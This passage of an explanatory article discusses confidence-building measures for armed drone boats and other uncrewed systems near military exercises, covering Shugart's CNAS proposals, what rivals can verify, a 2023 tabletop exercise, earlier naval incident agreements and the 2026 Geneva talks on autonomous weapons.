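**Loss of control.** Shugart also wants a way to announce that an uncrewed system has "gone rogue". A crewed ship that can't manoeuvre already gives a similar signal by showing two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. If a drone boat that had lost its link showed such a signal, a rival captain would have a reason to treat its approach as a fault rather than an attack.

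The signal works only if the boat or its owner detects the problem. A boat that has accepted a false satellite position, like the one in the earlier example of three navies, would not detect it. An owner may also prefer not to send the signal, because a rival could learn from it that the boat is easy to capture or that jamming has worked. A government could also use the signal as cover for a deliberate attack. Requiring armed craft to disarm themselves before signalling would help with that last problem, though nobody outside could confirm that they had done so.

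**Areas without armed drones.** Horowitz and Scharre suggested closing some areas, such as demilitarised zones or airliner routes, to autonomous systems. Such closures are most needed in disputed areas, where a government that agrees to keep its systems out may seem to give up its claim. Shugart's version avoids part of this problem because it draws no permanent line on a map. The two sides would agree in advance on types of area where uncrewed craft go unarmed, and either military could then announce a particular area during a period of tension.

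An exercise seems a natural occasion for such an announcement. If armed drone boats kept 20 kilometres from a rival's drill, one that strayed towards it at 40 km/h would take half an hour to arrive, long enough for one military to telephone the other. A drone flying at 100 km/h would take only 12 minutes.

### What a rival can check

Horowitz and Scharre would exclude autonomous systems from an area. Shugart would exclude the broader category of armed uncrewed systems, because a rival can't tell from the outside whether a system is autonomous. The table applies the division in Shugart's CNAS paper to a drone boat.

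| Question about a rival's boat | Can an outsider check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where is it, and how is it moving? | Yes, once detected | Radar and cameras show it |
| Does it carry the agreed lights and markings? | Yes | They are visible |
| Is the position it broadcasts correct? | Yes | An observer can compare the broadcast with radar |
| Does it keep to the rules in routine encounters? | Yes, over time | Its behaviour is visible |
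| Is it armed? | Sometimes | A missile on deck is visible, but explosives in the hull are not |
| Is a person controlling it? | No | The difference lies in software |
| What would make it shoot? | No | The answer is in its program or its operator's orders |
| Which government is responsible for it? | Often not | Makers sell one model to several countries, and companies operate some craft for navies |
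| How many others are nearby? | No | Small craft are easy to hide |

An outsider can't verify the facts that matter most for an accidental engagement. A rule that rivals must switch off automatic attack modes near each other's drills would address the danger directly, but neither side could tell whether the other had obeyed. Suspicion alone might then damage the agreement, even if both sides complied. Rules about distance, speed and lights are much easier to enforce, but they only reduce how often a weapon has the chance to make a mistake, not how likely it is to make one when it does.

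Horowitz and Scharre are more hopeful, because a boat's outward behaviour is visible even if its code is not. Observing behaviour works well enough for common situations, such as who gives way to whom, but works badly for rare ones, because a boat can pass safely many times and still have a rare error. An update the night before a drill could also change a boat's behaviour without changing its appearance.

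Even the distinction between remote control and autonomy may not last. Founders Pledge expects many remotely piloted systems to have autonomous functions that take over when someone disrupts their communications. A military's assurance to a rival that a person controls a boat would then stop being true once the boat's communications were jammed.

Inspections could settle some of these questions, but China's record on them is mixed. According to Shugart, Chinese officials tend to think inspections favour the stronger side and want trust to come before verification. American officials more often hope verification will produce the trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, which may be a reason to work through the naval symposium.

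### A game that began with a live-fire drill

In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested Shugart's ideas in a tabletop exercise, a game in which experts talk through an invented crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, ran it. In the game, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both sides had many uncrewed craft in the air and at sea. The organisers told each group of participants that a different set of confidence-building measures had been in place before the crisis, and the groups then worked out how events might unfold.

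The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejects or later breaks them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its systems this way anyway, and that a public declaration would put pressure on China. Shugart also compared following the rules to driving carefully, which reduces your risk of a crash even if other people drive badly.

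Arithmetic supports the driving comparison only up to a point. If boats on each side behave dangerously in 1% of encounters, about 2% of encounters go wrong. If American rules cut the American rate to 0.1% and China changes nothing, the total falls to about 1.1%. If both sides follow the rules, it falls to 0.2%.

Shugart also reports from the exercise that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when each side might want to use uncrewed craft to apply pressure at lower stakes. The right to suspend the rules makes such use easier, and a government that suspends them on the morning a drill begins may appear to be preparing an attack.

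This is the only published test of such rules that starts from a military exercise, but it is weak evidence. A game can show what a group of experts finds plausible, but it can't measure how often boats collide or shoot. Founders Pledge's account, which comes from a participant, lists American officials, officers, academics and people from AI companies, and mentions no Chinese officials. Founders Pledge had also given CNAS $100,000 for the project. One participant remarked that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before it, which suggests there was little earlier work to build on.

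### How well the older rules have held

The 1972 agreement is the best reason for optimism about such rules. Collisions and near-collisions between the American and Soviet navies became fewer and less severe after it, according to research that Shugart cites. Better relations generally may explain part of the improvement, since the two governments signed their first nuclear arms limits in the same week. Some incidents still occurred. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

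The American and Chinese rules have worked less well. Chinese warships have repeatedly come dangerously close to American ones since 2014, including in the South China Sea in 2018 and the Taiwan Strait in 2023. The memorandum should have prevented such approaches, which CNAS counts as violations of the collision regulations. In both the Soviet and Chinese cases, the state that broke the rules thought the other had no right to be there, and a rule about safe passing distances can't settle that disagreement. Chinese officials may also see some benefit in danger. Shugart thinks they deliberately make American operations near China seem riskier in order to discourage them.

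Rules can limit harm even when they are broken. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border. Soldiers still died in clashes there in 2020, but they fought mainly with fists and clubs instead of guns, which probably kept the number of deaths down. Relations got worse afterwards, and both sides now regularly violate the agreements. Shugart warns that one violation can weaken respect for a whole set of rules and, in a crisis, serve as an excuse to retaliate.

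This record mostly concerns people who chose to break a rule, so it leaves more room for optimism about accidental engagements. Neither side wants its software to shoot at the wrong ship, so a country has less reason to cheat on a rule that prevents it. However, such rules tend to cover software that other countries cannot inspect, and the rules they can check are the ones that navies break on purpose.

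### The 2026 Geneva talks

For more than a decade, diplomats in Geneva have instead discussed limits on the weapons themselves. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In the early hours of September 5, 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a non-binding text after three years of work. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, outlining the contents to delegates the following week. The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that the laws of war apply to it. It calls for human judgement and control, steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's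 life, and human accountability. Users must also be able to understand the weapon's likely effects.

The group had worked from a draft that changed repeatedly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Campaigners said governments weakened the definition and the protections for civilians in the last hours of the talks, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States had sought flexibility on human judgement. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the removal of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) made the same criticism but noted that a record number of states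 now supported negotiating binding rules.

The full membership met from November 16 until early on November 21. The members gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a political document to a treaty, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which cites The Guardian. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

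Neither result appears to address military exercises. In den Bosch's outline doesn't mention them, and the control it describes is meant to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, which generally doesn't apply to a peacetime drill. Confidence-building measures were on the expert group's timetable in 2023 and 2024, according to UNIDIR (2024), but the outline omits them too. The steps to reduce risk could still help indirectly, because a weapon that a government tests better before fielding should also be safer in a drill.

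### The case for binding limits

Supporters of a treaty think rules of the road don't address the main problem. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what, when or where it will strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also prohibit any that people can't meaningfully control. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

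These campaigners are concerned with war and civilians, but a ban on unpredictable weapons would also make exercises safer. Unlike an incidents agreement, it would protect a military's own troops and allies as well as its rivals. It would also apply before anyone loaded the weapon onto a ship, so safety wouldn't depend on two hostile crews following the same procedure at close range.

Shugart replies that a ban won't happen. Militaries already have weapons, such as the Harpy, that are hard to distinguish from autonomous ones, and remotely piloted drones have proved too useful to give up. Each side expects the other to jam its communications, so each wants weapons that can work without them. Shugart expects that militaries would abandon any promise of restraint in a large war. A ban on autonomy also has the same verification problem as an incidents agreement, because the forbidden part is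 software.

The difficulty of inspecting a rival's weapons from a distance is a weaker objection to a treaty than it sounds. Governments can't inspect one another's laser designs from a distance either, yet they banned blinding lasers in 1995. A treaty can work partly through a country's own lawyers, testers and procurement officials, who have to follow it whether or not a rival is watching. But the country has to join first, and some governments with the most advanced weapons oppose binding rules. Russia told delegates in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under control.

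Countries can pursue both approaches at once. The United States could declare now that its drone boats will follow the 2014 rules, while the Geneva group has until 2028 just to develop an instrument. Some observers and former officers want willing countries to negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block them. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the militaries that drill closest to their rivals might not sign it.
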